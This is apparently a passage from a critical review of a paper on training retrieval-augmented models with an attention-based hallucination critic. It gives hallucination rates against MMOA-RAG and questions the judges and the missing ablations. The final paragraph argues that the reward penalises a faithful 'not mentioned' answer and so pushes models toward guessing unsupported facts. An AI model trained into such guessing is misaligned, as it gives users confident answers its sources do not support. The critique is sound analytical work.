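F1 measures how closely the words of the answer match those of a reference answer. H is a risk score between 0 and 1 from a small network called a critic, which takes as input the size of the outputs of selected attention heads. The penalty is small. For an answer with an F1 of 0.8, raising the risk from 0.2 to 0.9 lowers the reward from 0.784 to 0.728.

The critic learned from pairs of true and false TruthfulQA answers and had an AUROC of 0.76 on new pairs. It had no training on whether documents support an answer, and the style of TruthfulQA's answers may account for some of its score. Even so, the trained systems gave fewer unsupported answers to RAGTruth questions than MMOA-RAG, an earlier three-part system whose reward is based on matching the reference answer:

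| Model | MMOA-RAG | With the attention-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 32.0% | 21.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30.3% | 24.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 31.0% | 27.7% |

GPT-4o-mini judged these answers. A second judge gave similar rates for the new method on two of the models, but Jia and colleagues don't report that judge's rates for MMOA-RAG, so the size of the improvement depends on GPT-4o-mini's judgments alone.

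It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the critic, because the paper gives no hallucination rate for the same system trained without it. For Qwen3 8B, the paper does report F1 on RAGTruth, which measures how well the answers matched the references. F1 was 44.4 without the critic and 47.9 with it. When the team shuffled the risk scores among answers, so that each answer received another's penalty, F1 was still 46.2. About half of the gain in F1 thus appeared even with uninformative penalties. The real scores led to much higher recall of the reference answer's words, 48.1% compared with 38.2% for the shuffled scores.

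One of the paper's examples shows how this reward can encourage guessing. The model was asked why the wife of Grand Duke Kirill Vladimirovich of Russia had died. None of the selected passages gave a cause, and the model answered "not mentioned". The reference answer was "stroke", so the model got no reward for a match, and the critic added a penalty for high hallucination risk. Jia's team present this as the critic catching a problem, but the answer was faithful to the passages. A model trained on many such cases would learn to name a cause of death that its documents don't contain. RLFR, by contrast, gives some reward for an honest retraction, though less than for a successful correction.
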